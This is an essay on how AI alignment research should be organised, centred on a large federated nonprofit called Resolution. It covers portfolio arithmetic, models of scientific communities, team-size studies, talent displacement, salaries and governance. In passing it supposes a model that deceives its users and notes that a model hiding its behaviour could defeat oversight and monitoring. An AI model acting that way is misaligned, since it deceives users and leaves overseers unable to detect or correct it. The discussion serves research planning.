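Suppose each research bet has a chance p of success, and the bets succeed or fail independently. A single bet fails with probability 1 − p, so n bets all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

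1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If ten bets each have an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A donor who put everything into one bet would have to raise its chance of success from 5% to about 40% to do as well.

Now suppose all ten bets rest on the same assumption, for example that small models are a good guide to much larger ones. If the assumption is false, all ten fail. For a fair comparison, each bet should still have a 5% chance of success overall, so its chance must be higher than 5% when the assumption is true.

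If the assumption has a 30% chance of being false, each bet's chance of success when the assumption is true is 0.05/0.7, or about 7.1%. The overall chance that at least one of the ten bets succeeds is then 0.7 × (1 − 0.9286¹⁰), or about 37%. If the assumption has a 70% chance of being false, each bet's chance when it is true rises to 0.05/0.3, or about 16.7%, but the overall chance of at least one success falls to 0.3 × (1 − 0.8333¹⁰), or about 25%.

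These numbers are only illustrations, but they show when concentration is dangerous. Suppose a merger creates the 30% risk that all the bets fail together, but also helps the researchers work better. If it raises each bet's overall chance of success from 5% to 5.7%, the chance that at least one succeeds returns to 40%. If the risk of shared failure is 70%, no improvement is enough, because the chance that at least one succeeds can never exceed 30%.

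A second organisation helps if it makes different mistakes. In the last column below, two organisations have five bets each, and each runs its own independent risk of a mistake that ruins all five:

| Chance of a shared mistake | Ten bets in one organisation | Five bets in each of two organisations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40% | 40% |
| 30% | 37% | 39% |
| 70% | 25% | 33% |

With the same ten bets, dividing them between two organisations recovers about half of the loss or a little more.

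The calculation assumes that people can recognise a success. If each of ten bets also had a 2% chance of appearing to work when it didn't, the chance of at least one false success would be about 18%. More bets therefore need more checking, although researchers working on one bet may be good at finding the flaws in another.

### How one institution can spread a mistake

Resolution's research directors have substantial autonomy, but they all report to Irving. An approach he underrates may never get a division, and several divisions may build on an idea he overrates. The directors are also all supposed to follow the principles of looking for reasons to be confident in a system before anyone builds it and taking advantage of automation. Both principles are reasonable but could be wrong. If the simplified models of training leave out whatever makes real networks dangerous, several divisions' proofs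 will fail for the same reason.

Hiring can have a similar effect. If every division hires people who are good at turning vague questions into theorems, the institution may have nobody who would point out that a particular question has no useful theorem, even if each hire is excellent.

Common tools are harder to judge, because they make a shared mistake more likely but also easier to correct once somebody notices it. When all divisions use the same AI agents and automatic checks, a faulty check lets the same kind of error through everywhere. But a team that discovers the fault can warn everyone at once, which is one of the founders' reasons for building a single organisation.

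Urgent work can narrow a research portfolio without anyone intending it. Suppose a new model starts deceiving its users, and each of five directors moves two people onto the problem. Each move is sensible, but after three such emergencies the long-term research may have nobody left. The founders worry that this could happen at Resolution, and they hope to prevent it by making the portfolio part of the culture from the start and by working with other independent organisations. Outsiders could check whether a fixed share of the budget goes to long-term work more easily than they could check the culture.

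### Mistakes that separate groups share

Small groups are not fully independent either. Coefficient Giving funds so much of the field that researchers may struggle to start work anywhere on an idea its grantmakers dislike. Many alignment researchers have worked for the same few employers, and several alignment nonprofits are in Berkeley, where people hear the same arguments from the same colleagues. Groups on different continents may also use the same AI model to check their reasoning and get the same wrong answer.

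A merger should therefore be compared with separate groups that already share some risk. Suppose the separate groups have a 30% chance of a shared mistake that ruins all ten bets, and merging raises it to 40%. The chance of at least one success then falls from 37% to 35%. Better collaboration could make up for that by raising each bet's chance of success from 5% to 5.4%. If the merger instead raised the risk of a shared mistake to 70%, the chance of at least one success would fall to 25%, and better collaboration could not make up the difference.

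Which of these cases is closer to the truth depends on where the mistakes come from. Two groups that share a funder and use the same AI models risk making the same mistakes whether or not they merge. Merging adds the risks of a shared chief scientist and shared hiring. Another Berkeley nonprofit with the same donor and former colleagues therefore adds less diversity than its separate legal status suggests. RESI, with its roots in cryptography, probably adds more. But it also relies on theory and automated research, so some mistakes could still make both groups fail.

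### Have the company labs converged?

The founders believe that most safety research at the company labs "has collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely empirical. They argue that a researcher might join a lab on the promise of pursuing something different and still end up working on urgent problems with present models. Irving's years at such labs make the claim somewhat more credible. But the founders made it in a post that was also meant to attract researchers, and they gave no count of the labs' projects.

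The labs combine character training, scalable oversight and monitoring, so they do not rely on a single defence. But all three methods depend on people or trusted AI models recognising bad behaviour, so a model that could hide its behaviour well enough might defeat them all.

The labs could answer with Amodei's old argument that good behaviour will carry over to more capable models. If it does, researchers' time is better spent improving a few methods that already work than starting many new ones that may fail. A company also has to keep its current products safe, and few theorists can help with that yet.

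People at the labs seem to want other approaches to exist. OpenAI helped fund the Alignment Project, and Clark welcomed Resolution's launch. Neither fact shows how many approaches the labs pursue themselves. A count of safety staff by research agenda would show this better, but even the total is a rough estimate.

### Why sensible researchers crowd together

Researchers can converge on one approach even when nobody tells them to. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined a community of chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that X-rays give each chemist a better chance, so everyone uses X-rays. If the structure can be found only by building models, the whole community fails, even though each member made a reasonable choice.

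To find a better division of labour, Kitcher let a method's chance of success depend on how many people use it. In one version, the chance is:

p(1 − e^(−kn))

Here n is the number of researchers, p is the method's chance of success with unlimited effort, and k measures how quickly its chance of success rises with effort. For simplicity, Kitcher assumed that at most one of the two methods can work.

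Suppose 100 chemists can use either X-rays, with p at 40%, or model-building, with p at 20%, and k is 0.05 for both. If all 100 use X-rays, their chance of success is about 40%. Fifty alone would have a 37% chance, so the other 50 add only three percentage points. The best division is 57 on X-rays and 43 on model-building, which gives a 55% chance. But a dozen chemists should all use X-rays, because even the twelfth adds more there than on model-building. So diversity is worth more to a whole field than to a group the size of ARC.

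Kitcher found that selfish chemists might do better than high-minded ones. Suppose whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. If all 100 chemists use X-rays, each has about a 0.4% chance of the prize. The first to switch to model-building has about a 1% chance, so others follow. In the illustration, they stop switching when 72 are using X-rays and 28 are building models. The community then has a 54% chance of finding the structure, which is almost the best possible.

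This fails if a method makes little progress until it has enough people. Nobody wants to be the first to switch, because one person would achieve almost nothing. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole team at once. Ten separate researchers might each wait for the other nine to take up an unfashionable method. The director of a large alignment organisation could move ten people to it on the same day, but could also move all ten to the fashionable method.

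Alignment also lacks the prize that leads Kitcher's selfish chemists to spread out across methods. Those chemists know each method's odds of success and can recognize a right answer when they find one. Alignment researchers disagree about the odds, and they may not find out whether a method works on superintelligence until superintelligence exists. In the meantime, they compete for grants and jobs, which usually go to work that looks promising now, and this could easily lead them to crowd into the same approaches.

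### When less communication helps

A community can also converge too early if its members learn from one another too fast. The philosopher Kevin Zollman explored this with computer models in papers from 2007 and 2010. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) explains the basic model using the example of doctors who choose between two drugs.

The old drug works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, but the doctors don't know whether the new one is slightly better or slightly worse. They begin with different opinions. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever drug seems better, then updates their opinion from the results. The doctors also see the results of the colleagues they are connected to.

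The new drug is better, but about 46% of the time it will, by chance, cure fewer than half of 1,000 patients. If every doctor sees every result, a few unlucky rounds can persuade them all to go back to the old drug. Nobody then tests the new one, so they don't discover their mistake. If the doctors are arranged in a circle and each sees only two neighbours' results, misleading results spread slowly. Some doctors keep using the new drug long enough to find out that it is better, and they gradually convince the rest. Zollman found that the less connected groups were slower but more often right.

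Research on stomach ulcers offers an example of a shared mistake. In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. The study had used a stain that shows these bacteria poorly. Decades later, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that the abandoned idea was mostly right, and they shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2005.

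Rosenstock and colleagues ran the model with a much wider range of values and found that the benefit of poor communication shrank as the new drug became more effective and as the group grew. With six doctors, the benefit was about two percentage points when the drug worked 51% of the time, and it practically disappeared at 53%. With 100 doctors and a drug that worked 50.1% of the time, the fully connected group chose correctly in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average, while the circle chose correctly in every run but took 1,977 rounds.

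Alignment may be a hard case where connections between researchers matter, since it has few researchers, little data and methods that are difficult to compare. But if superintelligence is three years away, the field doesn't have time to learn a hundred times more slowly. Rosenstock and colleagues also warn against basing advice for a real community on such models, because small changes to them can reverse the result. For example, in versions where researchers regularly try an option they think is worse, the better-connected group does best.

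That variation suggests a way to keep the frequent contact that Resolution calls for. Zollman's doctors go wrong because bad news leads them all to stop testing the new drug, and the news does no harm to a doctor who keeps testing it. A large organisation could share every result and still pay a few people to continue with an approach that most of their colleagues doubt. The directors would have to protect those people's jobs through a run of poor results, which is difficult when other divisions want the money.

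Disagreement is also useful only for a time. Wu and O'Connor (2022) point out in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that whatever keeps researchers working on different approaches can also stop them from agreeing quickly on a theory that works. Alignment researchers could lose a year if half of them refused to adopt a good method because they preferred their own.

A mixture of large and small groups may be a reasonable compromise. *Learning Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* examines models in which the best choice keeps changing. The best networks had one large, closely connected group and several smaller communities that made different choices and exchanged information with it slowly. This structure resembles one Resolution surrounded by independent nonprofits, and AI models also change quickly. But the result is mathematical and concerns simplified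 learners, so it supports the arrangement only loosely.

### Small teams and disruptive papers

Evidence from real science comes mostly from studies of team size. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, examined 42 million articles, 5 million patents and 16 million software projects from between 1954 and 2014. They used the measure of disruption that also appears in the studies of remote teams. For a given paper, let A be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and C the number that cite only its references. The score is:

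(A − B) / (A + B + C)

If 60 later papers cite only the paper, 20 cite both the paper and its references, and 20 cite only its references, the score is (60 − 20)/100, or 0.4. Scores run from −1 to 1, and more disruptive papers score higher.

Disruption scores fell steadily as teams grew. Among papers with a single author, 8.6% were in the most disruptive 5% of all papers, compared with 1.4% of papers with ten authors. But ten-author papers were 50% more likely than average to be among the most cited. The pattern persisted when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientists in teams of different sizes, so a preference for small groups among original scientists doesn't fully explain it. Small teams drew more on older and less popular ideas, and other researchers took longer to notice their work. Wu and colleagues concluded that science needs both small and large teams.

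Engineering and computer science were the only consistent exceptions. Researchers in these fields publish mainly at conferences, and the data did not include conference papers. This gap makes the results harder to apply to alignment, much of which is close to computer science.

In an interview, Evans went further and advised funders to behave like venture capitalists and "fund a bunch of smaller and largely disconnected efforts" (UChicago News, *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*). This fits the arithmetic of independent bets, but the study measured the size of teams, not how connected they were.

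### The dispute over the measure

The main criticism of these findings is that a longer reference list lowers a paper's score even if the paper is no less original, because later authors who cite it are more likely to cite at least one of its references too. Suppose anyone who cites a paper has a 3% chance of also citing any particular one of its references. The chance that they cite at least one is 14% if the paper has five references and 78% if it has 50.

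Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, showed how much this can distort comparisons over time. The average article in *Nature* had seven references in 1970 and 51 in 2020, and teams grew over the same period. They also objected to Wu and colleagues' use of percentile rankings, because most papers score close to zero and a tiny change in score can move a paper far up or down the rankings. When they analysed the raw scores of 7.8 million articles and controlled for the numbers of references and citations, they found that larger teams were slightly more disruptive, but they considered the effect too small to matter for policy.

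Their criticism also applies to the research on remote teams, including its contrast between the papers on DNA and the human genome. The DNA paper had six references and the genome paper had 452, so part of the large gap between their scores may come simply from the length of their reference lists.

Lin, Li and Wu (2025) defended the original finding in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*. They reproduced the positive link between team size and disruption but traced it to counting citations for only five years. When they counted for ten years or more, small teams were again more disruptive, even after allowing for references and citations. They argued that the work of small teams often takes a decade to be appreciated. If they are right, a funder who judges alignment groups by their first two years could close the most original ones.

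Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, ran 320 versions of an analysis testing whether small teams are more disruptive. In 58 of the 60 versions they thought best justified, small teams were significantly more disruptive. But the average difference between a team of two and a team of seven was only about 5% of a standard deviation, compared with about 30% between a typical author and one in the top tenth for disruption. Choosing the right people would therefore matter much more than team size.

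The latest study, *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026), reverses the original finding. Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from papers by larger teams until their reference lists were as short as those of single authors. Larger teams then scored higher whether citations were counted for two years or for thirty, so the short window can't explain this result. Huang and Xie also designed a measure that compares a paper with each of its references separately and averages the results. The average score on this measure rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

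Huang and Xie tested both measures on six lists of celebrated work, including papers that won Nobel Prizes. The new measure ranked a celebrated paper above an ordinary one at least 94% of the time on every list. The old measure did so between 26% and 79% of the time, which is a serious problem for it. However, celebrated papers attract many citations, so a measure that mostly tracked citations would also do well on this test. Huang and Xie acknowledge that their results don't show that adding an author makes a paper more disruptive.

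Leibel and Bornmann point out that someone with a radically new idea may have little earlier work to cite, so a short reference list can be a sign of originality as well as a source of bias. Deleting references can't resolve this problem. For now, the direction of the effect depends on how researchers measure it, so donors should give it little weight on either side.

### Teams inside organisations

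Even a firm result about team size would be weak evidence about organisation size. These studies measure team size by counting the authors listed on a paper, and about 98% of the articles Wu and colleagues studied had between one and ten. An organisation of eighty people could publish as sixteen teams of five, and a nonprofit of eight could work with universities on a paper with twenty authors. Author lists also leave out AI agents, although one researcher who directs many of them may do work that used to need a large team.

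The reasons offered for the small-team effect do not all favour small organisations. In The Conversation's *Want disruptive research?*, John Walsh, who studies science and innovation, suggests that small teams take more chances because they risk less money and fewer careers. If a five-person team inside Resolution failed, its members could move to another division, whereas the staff of a five-person nonprofit might all have to look for new jobs if their only line of research failed. That risk could make them more cautious about what they try.

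## Competition for experienced researchers

Resolution, a nonprofit, aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, but most experienced alignment researchers already have jobs in the field. When one of them joins Resolution, alignment gains what that person achieves there minus what they would have achieved otherwise. For example, if a researcher would have done eight units of useful work at ARC and does ten at Resolution, the field gains only two.

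What a researcher would have achieved otherwise includes their effect on other people. Someone who would have led a group would have given its members direction, and some of them may get much less done without it.

### An illustration with 40 hires

Suppose Resolution hires 40 experienced researchers, ten of whom would otherwise each have led five less experienced researchers. Suppose also that an experienced researcher produces one unit of research a year anywhere, and that a less experienced one produces 0.5 units with a good leader and 0.2 without. The field then loses 0.3 units a year for each of the 50 researchers left without a good leader, or 15 units in total. To make up for this, each of the 40 hires would have to become about 38% (15/40) more productive by moving.

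These numbers are invented, and the answer depends heavily on what happens to the fifty:

| What happens to the 50 people | Research lost per year | Improvement needed from each hire |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All find equally good leaders | None | None |
| Half find equally good leaders, half work without one | 7.5 units | 19% |
| All work without a leader | 15 units | 38% |
| All leave alignment research | 25 units | 63% |

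Leading a group takes time away from a person's own research, so the ten might get more done at Resolution than the illustration allows. But groups also train future leaders. If each of the ten groups would have trained one new leader within three years, the field will be short another ten leaders by then. This shortage hardly matters if superintelligence arrives in three years, but over ten years it could be the biggest drawback.

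Hires from outside alignment change the result more than anything else. Suppose 20 of the 40 come from mathematics or physics departments and are as productive as the rest, and five of the other 20 would have led groups. Twenty-five posts lose their leader, which lowers output by 7.5 units a year, but the newcomers add 20, so the field gains 12.5 units a year even if nobody becomes more productive by moving. The gain from hiring a company lab researcher falls somewhere between the gains from these two kinds of hire if, as Irving argues, the researcher's colleagues would take over part of their work.

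### If money is scarcer than leaders

Now suppose the ten would-be leaders have good plans but no donor will fund them. Their groups would not exist even if Resolution hired no one, so hiring the ten leaves no posts without a leader. If they would otherwise have left alignment, hiring them adds ten units.

In that case, though, the grant to Resolution may displace other work even if the hiring doesn't. At an assumed $300,000 per post, the ten leaders and their 50 staff would cost $18 million a year. The field still loses the ten groups if a donor gives Resolution money that would otherwise have funded them, but not if the donor would have left the money unspent.

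Leaders currently seem to be scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion this year and is advertising for founders. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders and concluded that even organisations with money couldn't grow quickly, because each senior researcher can supervise only a few people well. These organisations therefore hired mainly people who needed little supervision, and relied on recommendations from colleagues they trusted. The findings are a summary of impressions rather than a count, and MATS has a stake in the subject because it trains junior researchers.

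*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field had published about hiring, also found that senior researchers were scarce, especially research managers. It found that heads of operations were scarce too, and a group that can't fill that post may be unable to hire more researchers. The review found plenty of anecdotes about founders but no systematic data, so nobody can say whether ten is a sensible number for the illustration. Each hire would need to become 11% more productive if only three of the 40 would have led groups, and 75% more productive if 20 would have.

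### What Resolution concedes and what it has done

Resolution's founders anticipated much of this objection in their launch post. They acknowledged that donors already struggle to spend their money because too few experienced researchers are available to found new groups, and that Resolution might be recruiting the same people. They also had no plans to hire or develop researchers who still need substantial mentorship, and said this might hurt the prospects of people early in their careers. They would regret that, because new ideas become more valuable once machines can do more of the testing, and healthy sciences have usually depended on contact between generations to produce them.

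They proposed sharing results and tools, helping small groups raise money, and building close relationships with organisations that focus on training researchers. They also asked for suggestions on how the field could create something like postdoctoral posts for younger researchers with their own research agendas.

These remedies mostly give small groups money, tools or ideas. They don't replace a leader who has joined Resolution.

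One of the founders has since worked more directly on the shortage of founders. MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts (Resolution)* describes a stream (a set of fellows under one mentor) open to people starting AI safety research organisations. Holness-Tofts offers them an hour or two of individual advice a week on strategy, hiring and finding a co-founder. Other fellows can work on headhunting projects or join Resolution's operations team, where they might launch or revamp a fellows programme or write a management guide for researchers new to leading teams.

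Applicants to the stream should have impressive experience elsewhere, such as helping a start-up grow as an early employee, or a strong record of running AI safety programmes. Founders from outside the field would ease the shortage without taking leaders from existing groups. But they need separate mentorship on research direction, so many would still have to find an experienced alignment researcher to work with, and each mentor can advise only a handful of people. MATS has moved to three fellowships a year and added a track for founders and field-builders this autumn, which may matter more.

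Resolution's position on junior staff also seems to be softening. Gillen mentioned junior researchers as well as interns among the Agent Foundations team's later hires. In September, Resolution told applicants to its philosophy programme that senior hires might supervise or mentor more junior researchers, although "more junior" could still mean people with doctorates. Neither team has said how many junior researchers it would hire or when.

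### What Timaeus and AISI lost

Timaeus had about eight people in 2025, and four of Resolution's founders came from it, including Murfet, its head of research. More Timaeus researchers followed. They continued their work on singular learning theory at Resolution, so the research probably lost little and gained money and engineering help. Murfet had first entered the field from a university, so his entry took no one away from other alignment work.

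The loss may fall more on people who would have applied to Timaeus. In early 2025, Timaeus was recruiting researchers and engineers without requiring in-depth knowledge of singular learning theory. It was also recruiting a research lead, whose duties included helping the other researchers develop. Resolution has more positions but, at least at first, higher hiring standards.

AISI is much larger and reports having more than 100 technical staff. Irving was moving back to California anyway, so AISI would have lost him as a full-time chief scientist even if he had not founded anything. In *Reflections on AISI*, he said he would stay on as an adviser and invited experienced research directors to apply for his job. The founding of Resolution more plausibly caused the departures of Pfau, Holness-Tofts and others from the alignment team.

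AISI may find them hard to replace. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the institute finds it much easier to hire strong junior people than senior researchers, and that the juniors sometimes need more experienced advice. It was still recruiting at the time of the launch. UK AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* invited applications until 7 June for a team that works on the transparency of models. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported in August that Henry de Zoete, a government adviser on AI, had become director and Nate Burnikell chief strategy officer. Neither appointment fills the gap in scientific leadership, and it is unclear how far the institute's alignment research has suffered.

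The Agent Foundations team may have displaced less work elsewhere. MIRI's *Team* page lists Sam Eisenstat, one of the group's five members, as a researcher. MIRI now concentrates on communication and governance, so losing a theorist probably disrupts little of its main work.

### The 2023 argument for more organisations

Three years before Resolution's launch, people who wanted more AI safety organisations were worried that capable researchers could not find jobs. Existing groups and training programmes were turning away applicants whom leading technology companies would have hired. Some of these applicants could do independent research on short grants, but few with families or established careers would take that risk.

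Advocates of new organisations guessed that there were two to twenty times as many capable people as jobs, though they admitted they had no solid method for estimating this. The low figure was for people who could contribute within a month of starting, and the high figure also included those who would need up to six months and a decent mentor.

Advocates of many small groups knew that mentors were scarce, but thought that more organisations would produce more of them. Many potential mentors worked at company labs, where they had good pay and plenty of computing power but little reason to take on newcomers. Others could learn to lead research only by trying it. A new group didn't need an original agenda, these advocates thought, because it could spend its first year repeating and extending other people's work while its members developed ideas. Even if more than half of the new groups failed,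 little would be lost, because most of their staff would otherwise have done no alignment research. In the displacement calculation, this meant assuming that a new organisation's staff would otherwise have achieved close to nothing.

That assumption fits junior applicants better than the people who would lead them. When Timaeus announced its founding in 2023, it said AI safety was short of senior researchers and mentors, and that it hoped to bring in established scientists from universities.

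Critics replied that anyone able to found an organisation could probably manage a team inside an existing one and might achieve more there. Established organisations may also add more people each year. At 20% annual growth, an organisation of 80 people adds 16, while an organisation of five adds one. Defenders of new organisations answered that existing ones were hiring too slowly, that a founder with an unusual agenda might not find an employer who wanted it, and that some people couldn't move to a city with an alignment group.

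Until 2025 the field grew by adding groups while the average group stayed the same size, which gives the critics little support. Existing groups might still have grown faster with more money, but MATS found that some of the larger, well-established organisations had the capacity to take on more people and couldn't because of internal limits on headcount. Resolution, a new organisation, grew to nearly 30 staff within a couple of months, but it did so partly by bringing over existing teams, which did not add to the number of researchers in the field.

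### Posts for junior researchers in 2026

The shortage of posts has persisted for people at the start of their careers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026. The field's technical organisations had about 600 full-time staff in 2025, and at their past growth rate of 21% a year they would add only about 126 posts. The comparison is rough because some people complete more than one fellowship, others go back to their degrees, and recent funding has probably sped up hiring. But the field would have to grow several times faster than its past rate to employ even a quarter of the fellows.

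Many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Yet many also leave places unfilled, so their selectors evidently don't think most rejected applicants are ready. The selectors may be wrong, since some programmes receive thousands of applications and can spend little time on each. Organisations that advertise for generalists to handle operations and programmes also get hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet their expectations.

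Automation is further increasing the level of experience that employers want. The managers MATS interviewed said senior engineers get much more out of AI tools because they notice when a model's code is badly designed. Junior engineers often accept such code, and somebody has to rewrite it later. The interviewees expected to need fewer junior people to carry out technical tasks within two to five years. Most of the technical organisations also expected people who can create new research directions to become more valuable within two years.

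Resolution's early hiring plan makes sense for an organisation in its position. Irving told 80,000 Hours that his team at AISI had bet on building up the field, while Resolution is "pivoting more to the machines". But if every employer makes the same choice, fewer junior researchers will develop the judgement that these employers are looking for.

Company labs are easing part of the shortage of experienced researchers by training new ones. More than 200 people have been through the Anthropic fellows programme since early 2025, and over 65% of them have published work from it. OpenAI is running a pilot fellowship for outside researchers from September 2026 to February 2027. These programmes give people mentors and research to show employers. They also introduce many newcomers to alignment through the labs' own priorities, which are mostly empirical. A nonprofit that wants theorists in five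 years may have to train some itself.

### Moving people to more useful work

Employed researchers may still be in the wrong jobs, and critics of tiny nonprofits consider this a main reason to prefer larger organisations. A manager in a large organisation who needs three people for an urgent two-month project can ask other managers to lend them. Nobody has that authority across a dozen small nonprofits, each with its own mission and grants. Their leaders are especially hard to move to other work, because donors often support a group because of a personal relationship with its founder.

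Someone at a small group who wants to try something else usually has to resign and apply for another job, which can take two to six months or more. Projects that no longer make sense also tend to continue while their staff apply to one funder after another.

Suppose a better project becomes available to each researcher every 18 months. If moving to it takes one month inside a large organisation and four months between small ones, a researcher in the large organisation spends 17 of every 18 months on the best available project, compared with 14 for a researcher in a small one, a gain of 21%. That is more than half of the 38% improvement that the 40 hires needed. The real gain would be smaller, because people who are waiting to move still do some useful work.

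Specialisation also limits an institution's ability to reassign researchers. A mathematician who studies the geometry of learning can't take over a philosophy project next month. At Resolution, the directors would have to agree to lend people, and Irving told 80,000 Hours that staff should know they won't lose their jobs or resources without warning if one line of research does better than the others. This assurance makes Resolution a better place to work but restricts how quickly its leaders can redirect people.

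Small groups have their own advantage here because founders and early employees often work harder for an organisation that feels like theirs. The groups could also become more flexible without merging by lending each other staff for a few months, or by accepting each other's hiring tests so that a good researcher doesn't have to repeat the whole process.

### Pay

Resolution pays far more than the small groups did. In early 2025, Timaeus offered $70,000 to $140,000 a year for remote posts, while Resolution's operations staff earn $198,000, according to a listing on the Effective Altruism *Opportunities Board*. The September advertisement for Resolution's philosophy programme, based in Berkeley, gave five levels of pay. Researchers who can complete a well-defined project on their own usually start at level 3 or 4, and those who can lead a larger and vaguer area start at level 5. The top two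 levels are for exceptional candidates.

| Post | Annual salary |
| --- | --- |
| Timaeus, researchers and engineers (2025) | $70,000–$140,000 |
| Resolution, operations | $198,000 |
| Resolution, research scientist, levels 3 and 4 | $236,000 and $346,000 |
| Resolution, research scientist, level 5 | $451,000 |
| Resolution, research scientist, levels 6 and 7 | $670,000 and $930,000 |
| OpenAI, alignment researcher | $250,000–$445,000 plus equity |

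Resolution's salaries at its first three levels cover almost the same range as OpenAI's, but Resolution says it won't match OpenAI's equity. An OpenAI researcher with a salary of $400,000 and, say, $600,000 a year in shares would earn $1 million a year, more than Resolution's highest salary.

Higher pay may not be enough to end the shortage. According to 0dev's *AI Safety Sector Faces Severe Talent Shortage Despite $500,000 Salaries*, METR offers up to $503,000 and still can't recruit enough qualified researchers. This unsigned summary is weak evidence, but it fits what MATS heard from employers.

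Small groups will find these salaries hard to match. Eight researchers at $105,000, the middle of the old Timaeus range, cost $840,000 a year. At $291,000, halfway between Resolution's levels 3 and 4, they cost about $2.3 million, which a group with an annual budget of $2 million could not cover. Donors could fund higher salaries at small groups, but a grant of the same size would then support fewer people.

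Pay also affects where Resolution's recruits come from. A researcher at a small nonprofit might more than double their salary by joining, while one at a company lab might have to give up valuable shares. Money alone therefore attracts people most strongly from small groups, where a departure is most likely to leave others without a leader. It also attracts university mathematicians and computer scientists who don't already work on alignment, so hiring them takes nothing from existing alignment research.

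## Division autonomy, independence and institutional failure

Many of the people Resolution wants to hire could run groups of their own, so it has to offer them some of the freedom they would give up by joining. Resolution's launch post says that small alignment teams succeed through focus, opinionated leaders, distinct cultures and little time spent on coordination. The founders hope the federated structure will preserve these qualities in a much larger organisation.

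### What a research director controls

Research directors run their own areas and report to Irving. Resolution's advertisement for philosophers gives some idea of how this works. Applicants first meet the head of the philosophy programme and may later talk to another senior researcher. Early hires help shape the programme's agenda, and senior hires may represent the team when the whole organisation plans its research.

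Resolution appears to use one pay scale for everyone. Effective Altruism's *Research Engineer* lists the same five salaries for office-based engineers as the philosophy programme offers. Remote engineers at the first four levels earn about 40% less. If the same discount applies to researchers, a director can hire somebody in Melbourne but can't offer them a Berkeley salary.

Some engineers work inside a research programme, while others build automation tools. Both groups are useful to a director, but somebody above the directors has to decide whose requests the tool-builders handle first.

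| Decision | Who makes it |
| --- | --- |
| Research questions, methods and team culture | The area's director |
| Hiring | The area's director, sometimes with other senior researchers |
| Pay scale, security and shared tools | Central management |
| Which areas to open or close | Probably Irving |
| How much money each area gets | Probably Irving |

The founders didn't explain in their launch post who divides the money or closes an area, so the last two entries are guesses based on who reports to whom. As in other nonprofit corporations, a board should have the final say.

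### The Agent Foundations team

The Agent Foundations team is a good test of this arrangement, because its members arrived with doubts about part of Resolution's plan. Jeremy Gillen, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni had joined by September 2026. According to Gillen, their current subjects include how to understand concepts, what makes trust and authority legitimate, and better foundations for game theory.

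Engineers in most fields can reason precisely about situations they have never seen, such as whether a bridge will survive a storm stronger than any on record. AI developers can't do this for a model that keeps learning, modifies itself and deals with other agents. Gillen's team wants a theory that would at least let people ask precise questions about such a system. Gillen also wants the team to stay curious about the questions for their own sake, because researchers who lose that curiosity easily drift away from the deepest confusions.

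Besides help from AI, the team wanted the company of other people who love theory. But Gillen worried that Resolution's focus on automation might contribute to AI capabilities research, which could leave less time to solve alignment. An agent that can manage a long mathematical project may also be good at managing one to improve an AI model. For the same reason, the instructions that helped Resolution's agents formalise Hironaka's theorem might be useful to a company lab.

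Gillen's best guess is that Resolution will make the most of existing models and avoid automation research that might improve AI in general. Resolution's grant announcement rules out large training runs, which gives this guess some support. Even so, the team declined to endorse all of Resolution's other work, morally or technically, and expects to disagree with some of the other divisions' priorities. Resolution plans to publish some of its future discussions of the subject.

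Few employers let new staff announce such reservations on arrival, so this is good evidence that the team can speak freely, at least while its objections don't require anyone to give something up.

### A disagreement over direction

Suppose another division builds a tool that lets AI agents do research for weeks without supervision, and wants to publish it. The Agent Foundations team thinks the tool would mainly help companies build stronger models sooner. The team could take its objection through several steps:

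1. It refuses to use the tool or help to build it.
2. It argues against publication when the organisation plans its research.
3. It asks for the tool to fail Resolution's review for possible misuse.
4. It appeals to Irving, who has authority over both directors.
5. It asks the board to overrule Irving, objects in public, or leaves.

The team fully controls only the refusal, because its autonomy covers its own research and not another division's. If Irving approves the tool, the team can refuse to take part but can't prevent publication. As an independent nonprofit, the team would have had even less influence over the decision, though nobody would have associated its name with the tool.

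The philosophy programme could start a more awkward dispute. One question in its advertisement is whether people should delegate conceptual reasoning to AI models at all. If the philosophers concluded that people shouldn't, they would be rejecting a principle that all of Resolution's divisions are supposed to share. A director can presumably run a division with less automation than the others, but it is hard to see how one could run a division that opposes automation. Resolution deserves credit for paying people to ask the question, and their work will be more useful if other directors have to respond to an unwelcome answer.

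### A disagreement over budget

Funding decisions can limit a division's freedom even if nobody gives it orders. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Tom Reed asked Irving whether Resolution might one day put everything into a single bet because time was running out. Irving thought not, because spending on computing usually has diminishing returns, so even if one area is very promising, some resources should go to the others. He also expects people to still be arguing about timelines a week before somebody trains a superintelligence, so Resolution would probably never know when to drop its other bets. He was content for some areas to have only a few people.

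The model of diminishing returns used earlier, in which output is usable funding to the power of 0.7, shows how strong the first argument can be. Suppose, with invented budgets, that the Agent Foundations team has $3 million a year and a larger division has $20 million, and Irving considers moving $1 million from the small one to the large one. The small division's output would fall from 2.16 units to 1.62, a loss of about 0.53, while the large division's would rise from 8.14 to 8.42, a gain of about 0.28. Irving should move the money only if he thinks a unit of the large division's research is worth nearly twice as much as a unit of the small division's.

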